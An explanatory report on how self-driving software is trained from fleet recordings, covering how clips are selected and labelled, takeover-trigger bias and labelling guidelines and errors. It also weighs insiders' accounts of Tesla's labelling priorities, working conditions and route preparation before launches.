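# Data labelling and test operators in self-driving development, and how to assess insiders' accounts

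## How driving software learns from recordings, and who does the work

Data labellers and test operators both help develop self-driving software. A data labeller reviews recordings of traffic and adds descriptions, called labels, for training or testing the software. A label might be a box around a pedestrian or a judgement that the car's last manoeuvre was bad. A test operator, whom many sources call a test driver or safety driver, rides in a development vehicle and can take control from the software.

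Companies need these workers because engineers no longer write out most of a car's behaviour as rules. Instead, they train a model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, using data that people prepare largely by hand. A training program runs recorded examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the one the developers want, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After many adjustments, the model gives useful outputs for scenes that resemble its examples, but its outputs for other scenes may be unreliable. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the data as the limit on what a driving model can learn.

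### From the road to the model and back

Developers call the process a data engine or data flywheel. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a loop that flags a model's mistakes in use, sends them back for relabelling, retrains the model and releases it again. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) presents an open-source version that splits the work into acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment.

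In an invented example, a customer's car is driving itself along a suburban road in the United States while its owner watches. A school bus ahead has stopped and swung out its stop arm, the hinged stop sign on its side, which means other drivers must wait while children get on or off. The car does not slow down, so the owner brakes.

The car's cameras were running throughout, but little of what a car's cameras capture leaves the car. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the company makes no continuous recordings, and only two kinds of camera clip can reach it, each at most 30 seconds long. A "Safety Event" clip follows something serious, such as a collision or an airbag deployment. A "Fleet Learning" clip requires the owner's consent. Since nobody hit anything, the bus clip would most likely have reached Tesla only as a Fleet Learning clip, and only if the owner had agreed to share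 data. Companies also gather recordings with their own cars. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes marked, company-owned vehicles that collect road data for research, testing and development.

An upload trigger is the rule that decides which moments a car saves and sends for review. Xu and colleagues list typical ones: emergency braking, sharp turns, close encounters with other road users, and moments when the car's perception of the scene diverges from what it should be. In the bus case the trigger could be the takeover, meaning the moment a human takes control from the software. (Many sources say "intervention".)

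More clips arrive than anyone can label carefully, so an engineer or a search program has to select some. Suppose someone looking for school buses finds this one. A labeller then draws a box around the bus, marks the stop arm as extended and records that the car should have slowed. Software can do part of this work after the drive, which is known as auto-labelling. Unlike the car, it can use later frames. If a van half hides the bus and the whole bus is visible two seconds later, the program can fill in the earlier frames. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* recruitment page describes this kind of method, in which algorithms combine information from a vehicle's sensors across space and time. The output still contains errors, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that human review is slow because those errors are unpredictable.

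Developers call the finished labels ground truth and treat them as correct when they train or score a model. The name is a little misleading, because ground truth includes any labels that are wrong.

After training, developers test the model on recordings they held back from training. They also run it in simulation, and test operators take it out on real roads. Xu and colleagues recommend a staged release, first to a small fleet or a single region, with a quick way to restore the old version if safety metrics get worse. If a car running the new version fails when it meets another school bus, the process starts again.

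Companies divide this work between people and software in different ways. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, relies heavily on a program it calls the Critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the process: the Critic flags poor driving in recordings of driverless trips, developers generate better manoeuvres as training data, and a simulator tests the result before a safety review. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that this automation frees engineers to work on the most complex edge cases, which are rare traffic situations, or rare combinations of ordinary ones, that the system must still handle. Both are company blog posts written partly to impress, though there is no particular reason to doubt their outline of the process.

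### Two designs

What the labeller has to supply depends on how the engineers built the driving software.

The older design is modular, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides it into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. With the school bus ahead, the perception module might output "bus, stationary, 40 metres", the prediction module would estimate what the bus and any pedestrians will do next, and the planning module would choose a path and speed for the control module to carry out. Engineers can read what passes between the modules, so when the car fails they can check whether the perception module didn't detect the bus or the planning module didn't account for it.

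Perception modules need many labelled objects, and Kapse regards this dependence on human-provided information as a bottleneck. Perception errors also affect planning, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan. Even a correct output can omit details the planning module needs. If perception reports only a box and the word "bus", without the stop arm, the planning module cannot distinguish a bus that is letting children off from one waiting in traffic.

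An end-to-end model is a single learned system that turns camera input into driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common way to train one in two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the model learns to match what a competent human driver did with the wheel and pedals at each moment, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects for it to learn from that moment. The second phase focuses on edge cases from the fleet and from simulation. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to rewards for good outcomes such as wider safety margins. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, according to the paper, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network.

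Imitation is weak in rare situations because recordings contain few examples to copy and, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, people react inconsistently in such situations. A model trained on drivers who sometimes roll past a stopped school bus also learns from that behaviour. When an end-to-end model fails, there may be no intermediate output to inspect, and Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems for this reason.

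In practice the two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, since many systems called that keep a good deal of internal structure. Waymo began with separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and has since merged them into fewer, larger ones. Its software still produces explicit representations of objects and road features, and a separate program checks each planned path before the car follows it.

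The newer design still needs labellers. People have to decide which human driving is good enough to imitate, and to judge the model's own driving afterwards. Labellers also still draw boxes and lines. A May 2026 Reuters investigation reported that in the same year Tesla released version 12, its labellers spent hundreds of hours marking curbs and lane paint for a single robotaxi event.

### Supervised and driverless cars

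FSD, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a driver-assistance product. It can steer, brake, change lanes and handle junctions all the way to a destination, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In a driverless car, nobody on board has that duty. Engineers often call driver-assistance systems like FSD Level 2 and driverless cars Level 4.

Tesla also runs robotaxis on software related to FSD. It launched them in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and has since removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. These cars had driven one million miles without supervision by September 2026, as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo.

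The distinction matters for training as well as for liability, because a supervisor changes what ends up in the recording. When the owner braked for the school bus, the clip captured the human correction, so it cannot show whether the software would have braked half a second later or driven straight past. Waymo argues that human supervision can smooth over situations that a driverless car must handle alone, and that no amount of supervised driving replaces driverless miles. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion because most of its miles are driverless, but the limit on what a recorded takeover can show does not depend on Waymo's argument.

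### The people in the loop

Labellers at Tesla annotate examples of good and bad driving and report problems to engineers. Many carmakers buy labelling from other companies. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists at six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). The researchers describe a supply chain in which the carmaker, its direct suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers each use different labelling tools and quality checks. A labeller may therefore work for a supplier's supplier, and the interviewees said that not knowing what the labels were for was a recurring cause of problems.

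Test operators work on the road and may be employees or contractors. Their decisions about when to take the wheel also become data. Remote monitors watch a car's progress from a distance and step in when they judge it necessary. Tesla used both at its Austin launch, with one person in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely.

Engineers write the upload triggers, assemble the training sets, run the training and design the tests. Managers decide which failures to assign to a team and which can wait. Former Tesla labellers told Reuters that priorities kept changing on orders from the engineers and from Elon Musk, the chief executive. A labeller can label lane markings perfectly and have no influence on whether anyone investigates failures involving school buses.

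### Where a training gap begins

A training gap is a situation that the system handles badly because its training data left it out, included too little of it or described it wrongly. If the finished software still drives past the school bus in the earlier example, any of four things could have gone wrong.

1. No car recorded the situation. Perhaps the test fleet drove mostly during the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Or thousands of customers did stop for school buses, but so smoothly that no trigger fired, and their cars discarded the footage. That would be a real loss for an end-to-end model, since a calm, correct stop is the example it most needs to imitate.

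2. A car recorded it, but nobody selected it. The clip sits on a server under "hard braking, suburban road". The team that could have used it is busy with construction zones this quarter, and a search for school buses doesn't find it.

3. Someone selected it, but the label was wrong. The labelling form had a box for "bus" and none for the stop arm, so the labeller entered an ordinary parked bus, which a car may pass. Or a reviewer who overlooked the arm marked the owner's braking as unnecessary. Training then pushes the model towards the mistake.

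4. The label was right, but the situation was too rare in training, or missing from the tests. A few dozen correct clips among millions of ordinary ones may hardly move the model's numbers, so the failure goes uncorrected. If the test recordings contain no stopped school buses either, the new version can score better than the old one while the fault remains, and nobody notices.

These four faults look the same to a bystander, who sees a car pass a bus, but their remedies differ. The company would have to collect new recordings in the first case, search its archive in the second, and correct labels (and probably the labelling rules) in the third. In the fourth, it would have to give the existing clips more weight in training or add school buses to the tests. Several faults can also occur together, and some failures have nothing to do with training data. For example, sun glare may have blinded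 a camera, or a hand-written planning rule may have been wrong. Former Tesla labellers have described FSD failing to stop for real school buses, but a video of such a failure would not by itself show which explanation applies.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

An investigator looking for the cause would need the stored clips, their labels, the rules the labellers followed and the contents of the test set. Companies keep most of this secret. Reuters found that Tesla publishes headline safety figures but withholds the crash data behind them. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, which explains what data customers can obtain about their own vehicles, allows the company to demand confidentiality agreements where the data involves trade secrets. It also warns that a recording may not capture an entire event. It says Tesla collects video in "limited scenarios" but does not list which ones trigger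 a fleet-learning clip.

Waymo is more open about its safety results and publishes some of them in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. But its two accounts of the training loop include no labelling instructions or internal test scores. Academic specialists also have to rely on public information. Xu and colleagues use public descriptions to compare Waymo's methods with Tesla's, and caution that the internal details are "not fully observable".

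The remaining sources are the people who did the work, and their knowledge is also limited. Tesla's managers controlled access to the footage, so a labeller there saw the clips they were assigned and might never see the software's worst failures.

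## Choosing which recordings are labelled

Labellers see a tiny fraction of what a fleet records. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one search at Waymo, which went through 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find difficult clips for a public research dataset. Automatic rules cut that to 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of what the rules had found, roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

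Waymo may well keep more than that for its own training, but any developer with a large fleet has to make similar cuts. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, said in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the fleet produces far more driving data than Tesla could ever store. Somebody has to write the rules for what to keep, and if no rule detects a mistake, the recording of it is discarded.

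### Triggers in the car

The simplest upload triggers respond to violent events, such as a collision or braking above a set threshold. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) describes the industry as relying largely on such rules, with filters for collisions, high-risk manoeuvres and disengagements (takeovers or system shutdowns as counted in company or regulatory figures). Some researchers also use time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Any such rule needs a threshold, and setting it low fills the servers with ordinary stops at traffic lights, while setting it high excludes near misses that the driver handled smoothly.

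Other triggers detect specific objects or events. Rivian, an American electric-car maker, explained its version at a public event in December 2025. Software in each customer's car continuously identifies what is around the car, and a recorder checks the results for things such as a jaywalking pedestrian, a car running a red light or a large animal. An engineer who wants more examples of something can send a new trigger to the fleet without waiting for the next software update. Tesla's Elluswamy described small neural networks that target specific scenarios in a similar way.

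This method fails when the car's software doesn't recognise an object. If it classifies a deer as a bush, the "large animal" trigger doesn't fire, and the engineers don't get the clip they needed.

Developers can get around this by comparing the software with the person driving. In Tesla's "shadow mode", the software plans a path while a human drives, and the car marks the moments when the two diverge. Rivian runs a similar comparison. Nobody has to name the situation beforehand, but the method treats the human's driving as correct, and sometimes it is poor. Rivian's presenter admitted that in a lot of the company's recordings, drivers slow almost to a stop at a stop sign and then roll through. If the software has learned to do the same, the comparison doesn't flag the mistake. Rivian deals with this later, in training, where a program ranks the model's possible paths by the rules of the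 road and places a full stop higher.

### Searching the archive

Engineers can search clips once the cars have uploaded them. At Waymo, auto-labelling had already marked the objects and road layout in the logs, so Xu, Lin and colleagues could write rules to find categories such as construction zones, groups of cyclists and emergency vehicles blocking the road. For some rare objects, they used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search the database. An engineer looking for stopped school buses could use either method, but would find them only if the cars had uploaded some.

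NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) selects clips that contain an explicit driving decision, then balances the number from each type of scenario. When the car is reacting to something, the key moment is about half a second before it changes its behaviour. This sensibly avoids hours of uneventful driving. However, a rule like this can't identify a key moment when the car fails to react, such as when it drives straight past a stopped school bus.

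Engineers can also start from failures they already know about. In *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a simulated driving challenge, the developers first added clips of under-represented situations, such as rare lane changes. After a round of training, they looked for clips resembling the scenarios in which the model had scored badly. They did part of this with scene embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each clip so that similar scenes get similar numbers. Engineers can use these to find clips unlike anything in the training set, or clips similar to a known failure, which are probably relevant to fixing it. The developers chose 1,400 clips this way, but only from a labelled subset of 10,000, so they never considered most of the full collection of about 300,000.

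Uncertainty sampling prioritises the clips on which the model is least certain, such as one where it gives nearly equal weight to stopping and to driving on. The evidence for this method is mixed at best. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares several methods on a combined score for safe and rule-abiding driving. In one set of results, the original model scored 83.97. Adding randomly chosen clips raised the score to 84.66, adding the most uncertain clips raised it to 84.50, and adding clips chosen to cover the variety of the whole collection raised it to 85.29. Repeated runs differed by about half a point, so uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection here. This is only one benchmark, but there is also reason for caution in general, because a model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned that a stopped school bus is just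 a parked bus, it will show no uncertainty, and the method will not prioritise the clip.

### What a takeover trigger misses

Takeovers are an attractive trigger because they are cheap and a person has already signalled that something was wrong. Training on recordings of them can improve a driving model, up to a point. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. The researchers trained a driving model on 11,162 of these recordings and tested it in computer reconstructions of difficult real scenes. The model got through 70.9% of the scenes before this extra training and 75.3% after learning to copy what happened in the recordings. It reached 81.6% when the training also allowed for drivers who had reacted too late or had no need to intervene.

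That last gain suggests how noisy takeovers are. *DRARL* (2025) uses disengagements from robotaxis but excludes some because the driving software had not failed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) adds that a logged disengagement can follow a driver's input, a cancellation or the system's own exit, and that timing alone does not always show which came first.

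Since spring 2026, Tesla has asked drivers to give a reason each time they take over from Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. The prompt stays on the screen until the driver picks "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. The answers should help engineers sort the clips, although several owners told Electrek that they tap an option at random to clear the screen.

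Better sorting cannot help with errors that drivers tolerate, because the company never receives clips of them. In an invented example, a fleet makes two errors equally often. One is braking sharply for no reason, which usually makes drivers take over. The other is driving somewhat above the speed limit, which hardly any drivers mind. The company saves a clip only when a driver takes over, and it has enough staff to label a tenth of the clips it saves.

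| | Sharp braking | Mild speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Times the error occurs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of cases in which the driver takes over | 80% | 2% |
| Clips saved | 800 | 20 |
| Clips labelled | 80 | 2 |

The labellers see 80 clips of one error and 2 of the other, speeding, and could reasonably conclude that the first is forty times as common. Hiring more labellers would not correct this. Even if they labelled every saved clip of speeding, they would have only 20, because the cars discarded the other 980.

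Real drivers seem to overlook or tolerate many errors. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 online clips of automated cars making minor errors, such as weaving within a lane, and used clips like these to survey more than 400 people. Two-thirds failed to recognise the risk before the error happened. Participants also judged risk more by how bad the outcome might be than by how likely it was, so a common error that looks mild probably prompts few takeovers. Real drivers with their hands near the wheel may be quicker to notice than people watching a video at home.

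The mix of takeovers in China is consistent with this pattern but does not prove it. Navigation, lane changes and obstacle avoidance account for nearly 92% of the cases that Ren and colleagues describe, which leaves about 8% for braking, traffic signals and everything else. There may have been few takeovers at traffic signals because the software handled them well. Takeover records cannot show whether it did, because they leave out errors that nobody corrected.

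To catch a tolerated error, a company needs a trigger that does not depend on the driver's reaction. A trigger for speeding is easy to design because it only has to compare the car's speed with the posted limit. If the car knew the limit every time, that trigger would save all 1,000 clips in the example, and the labellers would see 100 of them.

Waymo has to work this way, since its driverless cars have nobody on board to take over. It uses complaints and comments from riders and local residents, as well as its Critic program, which looks for uncomfortable braking and unsafe driving. Waymo builds the Critic from the same underlying AI model as the driving software, so both could misinterpret the same situation. Reports from people outside the car are a useful check on such shared errors.

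### Who decides what matters

Developers will write a trigger for speeding only if someone considers it a problem. Five former Tesla labellers told Reuters that FSD clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them gave it low priority. One described cars exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", and another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. If these accounts are right, at least some recordings of speeding reached labellers, and the company gave the problem low priority afterwards, when it chose what to work on.

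More charitable explanations are possible. A customer who selects "Mad Max" is asking for faster driving. Engineers can also limit a car's speed with a setting, without labelling any clips, and a labeller might not know whether another team was doing that. Even so, driving at 60 in a 25 zone is not a minor fault.

Four former employees said Tesla often started labelling projects because of news reports or social media posts. News reports of FSD-driven cars failing to stop at railway crossings led to a project on crossings. Another project, on sunlight, followed a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

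A viral video may show a real failure that every trigger missed, and a company that ignored it would deserve criticism. But public reports have much the same bias as takeovers. People post what frightens or amuses them, so they are unlikely to post a car doing 42 in a 35 zone. If both sources over-represent dramatic errors, using them together doesn't correct the bias.

In July 2024 Business Insider published interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of them anonymous. According to Electrek's (2024) summary, workers said that clips from Elon Musk's cars received meticulous scrutiny and that data from well-known drivers, such as YouTubers, got "VIP" treatment. These claims predate the robotaxi service. The later Reuters interviews describe priorities that shifted on Musk's orders, which is consistent with the practice continuing but does not show whether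 it did.

If the claims are true, the practice affects fairness between customers and could also mislead the many people who judge FSD by influencers' videos. An influencer who films the same route after every update would be testing the software on roads where Tesla had already looked for faults and fixed them, and viewers would have no way of knowing this.

### Preparing a route before a launch

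The most serious claims in the Reuters investigation concern two public events. In October 2024 Tesla showed prototypes of its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, driving around the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. Two former labellers said that for weeks beforehand, staff drove the prototypes every night from 6 p.m. until dawn and filmed the route. Labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating the footage.

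Two employees with direct knowledge said that Tesla spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features of the Austin service area before its robotaxi launch there in June 2025, and that labellers annotated this video too. Three said that the Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One former employee said that the car can't "get creative" outside what it has been trained on.

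One reading is that this was ordinary local validation, since it would have been reckless for a company to carry the public through Austin without studying the streets first. Waymo openly does this kind of validation, and uses detailed maps to start it in a new place. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that in each new city the company compares its driving with an established baseline, looks for unusual local features and refines the software where necessary.

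The other reading, held by four of the former employees, is that Tesla staged a demonstration that made its software look more general than it was. Their case depends more on Musk's statements than on the labelling. He had dismissed Waymo's local approach as fragile, and in January 2025 he described the coming Austin service as a "generalized AI solution" that needed no high-precision local maps.

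Both readings can be true of the same work, since careful preparation makes a launch safer but also makes it weaker evidence about unprepared streets. Validation is a more natural explanation for the work in Austin, where a continuing service followed, and the objection there is mainly to Musk's description. The Warner Bros. event was a single evening on a private lot for an invited audience. Preparing for it was prudent because guests were around and the cars had no steering wheels, but a smooth evening there was very weak evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary road.

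The former employees also said that such preparation could not work on a broad scale. This forecast is doubtful if taken literally, since Reuters notes that Waymo maps cities before launching in them and operates in 11 American metropolitan areas. It is more convincing as a claim about speed. In July 2025 Musk predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year, which was always unlikely if each new area needed months of filming and labelling. Assessing the forecast properly would require knowing how much work each additional city takes. Waymo reports finding fewer local peculiarities with every city but gives no numbers, and Tesla has published nothing comparable.

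### What local tuning does to test results

When developers train a model heavily on one area, it can learn things that hold only there, such as the position of a hard-to-see stop line at a particular junction. That knowledge raises its score in tests on the same streets. The score is accurate for those streets but overstates how well the car will drive elsewhere.

Suppose a tuned car makes one error per 1,000 junctions inside the prepared zone and one per 100 outside it. If 90% of its 10,000 test junctions are inside, it makes about 19 errors. If the company later splits 10,000 junctions evenly between the two areas, the same software makes about 55. The error rate has nearly tripled, and someone who saw only the totals might blame the latest update. A company can also improve its average just by driving more in the area it knows best.

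Training on a narrow selection can also make a model slightly worse at other things. In the Chinese study, copying the takeover recordings raised success on left turns across oncoming traffic from 43% to 64%, but success when other cars cut into the lane ahead fell from 87% to 85%. The drop is small and concerns a type of situation, not a place, but a developer who tested only left turns would have missed it.

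The usual safeguard is to keep some places out of training. In the Waymo dataset, several cities appear only in the test set, so a model cannot score well there by memorising the streets. A robotaxi service could run an equivalent check by testing the same software version, with safety drivers, in a similar district that nobody had filmed or annotated, and comparing the errors per mile. Tesla's headline safety figures do not separate prepared streets from unprepared ones, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

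## Writing labelling rules and applying them

The labeller who receives the clip of the stopped school bus follows a guideline, a document that lists what to mark, how to mark it and what to do when the picture is unclear. Engineers write the guideline, ideally with help from labellers and other specialists. A mistake in it usually does more damage than a slip by one labeller, because everyone who follows the guideline repeats the mistake.

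Much of the public evidence about how this work goes wrong comes from the interview study by Saeeda and colleagues. They held 19 interviews with 20 specialists and identified 18 recurring types of error from more than 50 hours of transcripts. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) use the same interviews in *RE for AI in Practice* to look more closely at guidelines, so the second paper adds useful detail but isn't independent evidence.

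### Choosing what to label

Engineers first choose the classes, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the attributes, which are further details such as whether a bus has its stop arm out. A longer list covers more, but it takes more time to apply and gives people more boundaries to disagree about, such as the one between a van and a truck. One interviewee described using a class list from the United States that didn't include trams.

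Even a stop sign is harder to define than it seems. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports on a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, about teaching cars to recognise them. Construction workers wave stop signs, school buses carry them, and some stand next to other signs, so the label "stop sign" alone doesn't determine whether the car has to stop.

One interviewee in the Saeeda study recalled confusion about whether to mark a pedestrian on a scooter as "relevant", because the guideline did not strictly define the word. In training, an unmarked person normally counts as background. If only some labellers mark scooter riders, the model receives contradictory examples. If none do, the labels are consistent, but the model learns to treat people on scooters as background. *RE for AI in Practice* mentions a similar doubt about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian.

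### Writing the rules

A perception specialist at a labelling company told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers should not have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline. But a short guideline cannot cover every situation, and a data scientist in the study called brevity and full coverage contradictory aims.

Short rules can also be ambiguous. Under the rule "Mark only the visible parts", if a van hides the middle of a bus, one labeller may draw a single box across the gap while another draws two. The choice can affect safety. A testing specialist at a carmaker warned against boxes that are too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems when the car tries to avoid it.

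Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a template that separates ordinary rules from rules for edge cases and exceptions. Applied to the school bus, it might produce these invented rules:

- Standard: draw a box around every bus and record whether its stop arm is folded or extended.
- Edge case: if something hides the arm throughout the clip, choose "unknown".
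- Exception: if glare has wiped out the picture, return the clip with a note and do not label it.

The "unknown" option is easy to forget. Without it, a labeller who cannot see the arm has to guess "folded" or "extended", and the training program treats the guess as fact.

The template also includes a card for the customer and the labelling company to fill in before work starts. It records what the labels are for, who owns the guideline, how labellers will be told about changes and how often someone will check the work. The researchers tried the template on one automotive case and compared it with the 18 error types. These checks are a reasonable start, but they do not show that labellers who use the template make fewer errors.

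### Training labellers and checking their work

A machine-learning specialist told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers complain about not knowing what their labels are for and say they could do better work if they knew. A loosely drawn box around a bus does little harm if engineers only want to search for buses, but it matters if they will use the label to teach a car how much room to leave. The purpose of a label can get lost between a carmaker and its suppliers, and even within one company people may explain a rule in a meeting and never write it down.

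Labellers may also need to know a lot of traffic law. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes a Business Insider report in which Tesla workers said that a single workflow could include clips from any number of countries, and that they had to keep track of each region's road rules.

A supervisor or second labeller usually checks some of the finished work. Reviewers make mistakes too, and may change a correct label because they interpret the rule differently. Checking less saves money, but *RE for AI in Practice* reports that cuts such as halving the rate of manual review let wrong labels through in the unchecked data.

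### Doubtful cases and changes to the rules

Nobody can write rules for situations they haven't thought of, so labellers need a way to ask about a strange clip, and the answer has to reach everyone on the project. Interviewees often said that this feedback loop was missing. Without it, two labellers might make different decisions about how to label a scooter rider, and the engineers would never learn that the guideline needs another rule.

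Changing a guideline halfway through a project can make earlier labels wrong. Suppose engineers add the stop-arm attribute after labellers have finished several thousand bus clips. If the labelling software fills the empty field with "folded", some of the old clips will now be mislabelled. The company can avoid this by leaving the field blank or relabelling the clips, but relabelling is expensive. One data scientist estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. The figure is only one person's estimate, but it is plausible that fixing errors costs more. Recording which version of the guideline each label followed takes little effort and lets engineers find the old labels later.

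### The 18 types of error

Saeeda and colleagues group labelling errors under completeness (whether anything is missing), accuracy (whether the label is right) and consistency (whether another person or tool would have given the same label).

| Completeness | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attributes | Wrong class | Disagreement between labellers |
| Missing feedback loop | Badly drawn boxes | Ambiguous instructions |
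| Privacy and compliance omissions | Too much or too little detail | Labellers not knowing the purpose |
| Missing edge cases | Insufficient guidance | Poor hand-offs between teams |
| Selection bias | Errors from human or software bias | Too little review and logging |
| Sensors out of step or badly calibrated | | Lack of shared standards |
| | | Labels that don't line up across sensors |

Several of these types are really causes of bad labels, and they overlap. For example, a vague sentence in a guideline could count as insufficient guidance or as ambiguous instructions. Those two types were the most frequently mentioned in their groups, so the interviewees put much of the blame on the rules. But most interviewees were engineers, researchers or quality specialists, and people who label for a living might have stressed pay and deadlines more.

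The study is good evidence of what specialists consider important, but weaker evidence of how often each error occurs, because the researchers counted mentions in interviews and did not inspect labels. They also left out errors mentioned three times or fewer, so the list could omit a rare but dangerous one, although they discuss some of these separately. One of the researchers works for Kognic, a labelling company. Four practitioners reviewed the list and found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that safety engineers keep. The researchers did not train a model on good and bad labels to compare the results, so the study cannot show which of the 18 errors make a car drive worse.

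### Pay, speed and turnover

Dull, badly paid and rushed work makes many of these errors more likely. Five former Tesla labellers told Reuters that their unit had chronic turnover because the work was monotonous and the pay generally low. Al-Sibai's *The Tesla Workers Dealing With Autopilot Data Are Treated So Strangely*, which draws on Business Insider's interviews, gives the pay as about $20 an hour. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* quotes a former employee who said a labeller could spend eight hours a day for months marking only lane lines and curbs.

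When experienced labellers leave, the team loses their knowledge of how to handle doubtful cases, especially if nobody has written it down. Fast hiring has a similar effect. If the Utah staff did double in the six months before the Austin launch, about half or more had been in the job for less than six months when the service opened. Shifting priorities add to the problem because people have to learn new rules before they have mastered the old ones.

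Tesla workers also said that software tracked their speed and keystrokes, and some said they could lose their jobs for falling five minutes short of a minimum work time of five to seven hours. In *Tesla Autopilot developers told to ignore road signs, mind their own business*, Mulach reports an employee's claim that staff could be disciplined for spending too long outside the labelling software, even to look up traffic laws or Tesla's own labelling policies. If this is true, a labeller who didn't recognise a foreign road sign had a good reason to guess rather than look it up.

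An employer can reasonably check that people are working. These accounts make it plausible that the conditions caused labelling errors, but they cannot show how many, because none compares error rates before and after a change in conditions. The European interviews describe similar pressure, including a complaint that low pay makes it impossible to attract specialists.

### Labels made by software

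Auto-labelling removes some of this monotony. It has been common in the industry for years. The robotaxi developer Motional described its system in *Technically Speaking* (2021).

Tesla's *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, a patent granted in February 2025, explains one labelling method through the example of a lane line that disappears around a bend. As the car drives along the line, perhaps for 30 seconds, its cameras record each stretch from close up. The software takes the most accurate view of each stretch, uses the car's recorded movement to place it in three dimensions, and joins the stretches into one curve. It then labels an early image, such as the first, with that curve. A model trained on many images labelled this way learns to predict the whole line from a single image, including the part that is out of view.

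The same method can label behaviour. If a car in the next lane later moves in front, the software can mark the earlier images as the start of that manoeuvre. Radar can supply distances and maps speed limits. A patent describes an invention, though, and Tesla may do something different in practice.

Later frames are most useful for labelling things that stay the same, such as lane lines. A school bus, however, folds its stop arm once the children have crossed. If a van hides the arm until it folds, a poorly designed program could label it "folded" in the earlier frames, when the car should have stopped. The patent also allows a neural network's output to be used as data for labelling, in which case a new model can inherit the old one's mistakes.

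Software can also spread one error across a large number of clips. Singh, in *How Tesla Will Automate Data Labeling for FSD*, explains a Tesla patent application for a system that combines recordings from many cars into a 3D model of a place and uses it to label new clips. If the model puts the stop line at one junction two metres too far forward, and 5,000 clips show that junction, all 5,000 labels will have the same error. People labelling the clips by hand might make more mistakes, but many of the mistakes would differ, so training could partly average them out, which it cannot do with an error that is always the same. A shared model does, however, let someone who notices the mistake correct all 5,000 labels at once.

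This makes human review important but also changes the reviewer's job. *TeslaMagz's Tesla 2D-to-3D annotation system* describes another Tesla patent, in which software uses labels from camera images to find the same objects in 3D sensor data, and people verify or correct the result. Reviewers may trust the software too much. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues about labellers who had "rubber-stamped" software suggestions.

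### Judging the driving

Much of the labelling for an end-to-end model consists of judging driving. For Waymo's public dataset, for example, Xu, Lin and colleagues gave trained raters a difficult scene and a set of possible paths for the car. The raters picked three paths that differed from one another, started each at 10 points and deducted points for faults. They could deduct more when a path had several faults. The scores cover bad paths as well as good ones, which helps a model learn the limits of acceptable driving.

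Guidelines for scoring driving are harder to write than guidelines for labelling what a picture shows. Whether a stop arm is extended is a matter of fact, even if the picture is unclear, but a driving score depends partly on how the company wants its cars to drive. Two careful raters can reasonably disagree about whether a late but safe stop deserves eight points or six.

Developers are automating these judgements too. A recording shows only the path the car took, so *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration (2026)* generates alternatives and has a program score them. Each path gets six scores and an overall one. The trained model then chooses among 64 candidate paths, each covering the next four seconds.

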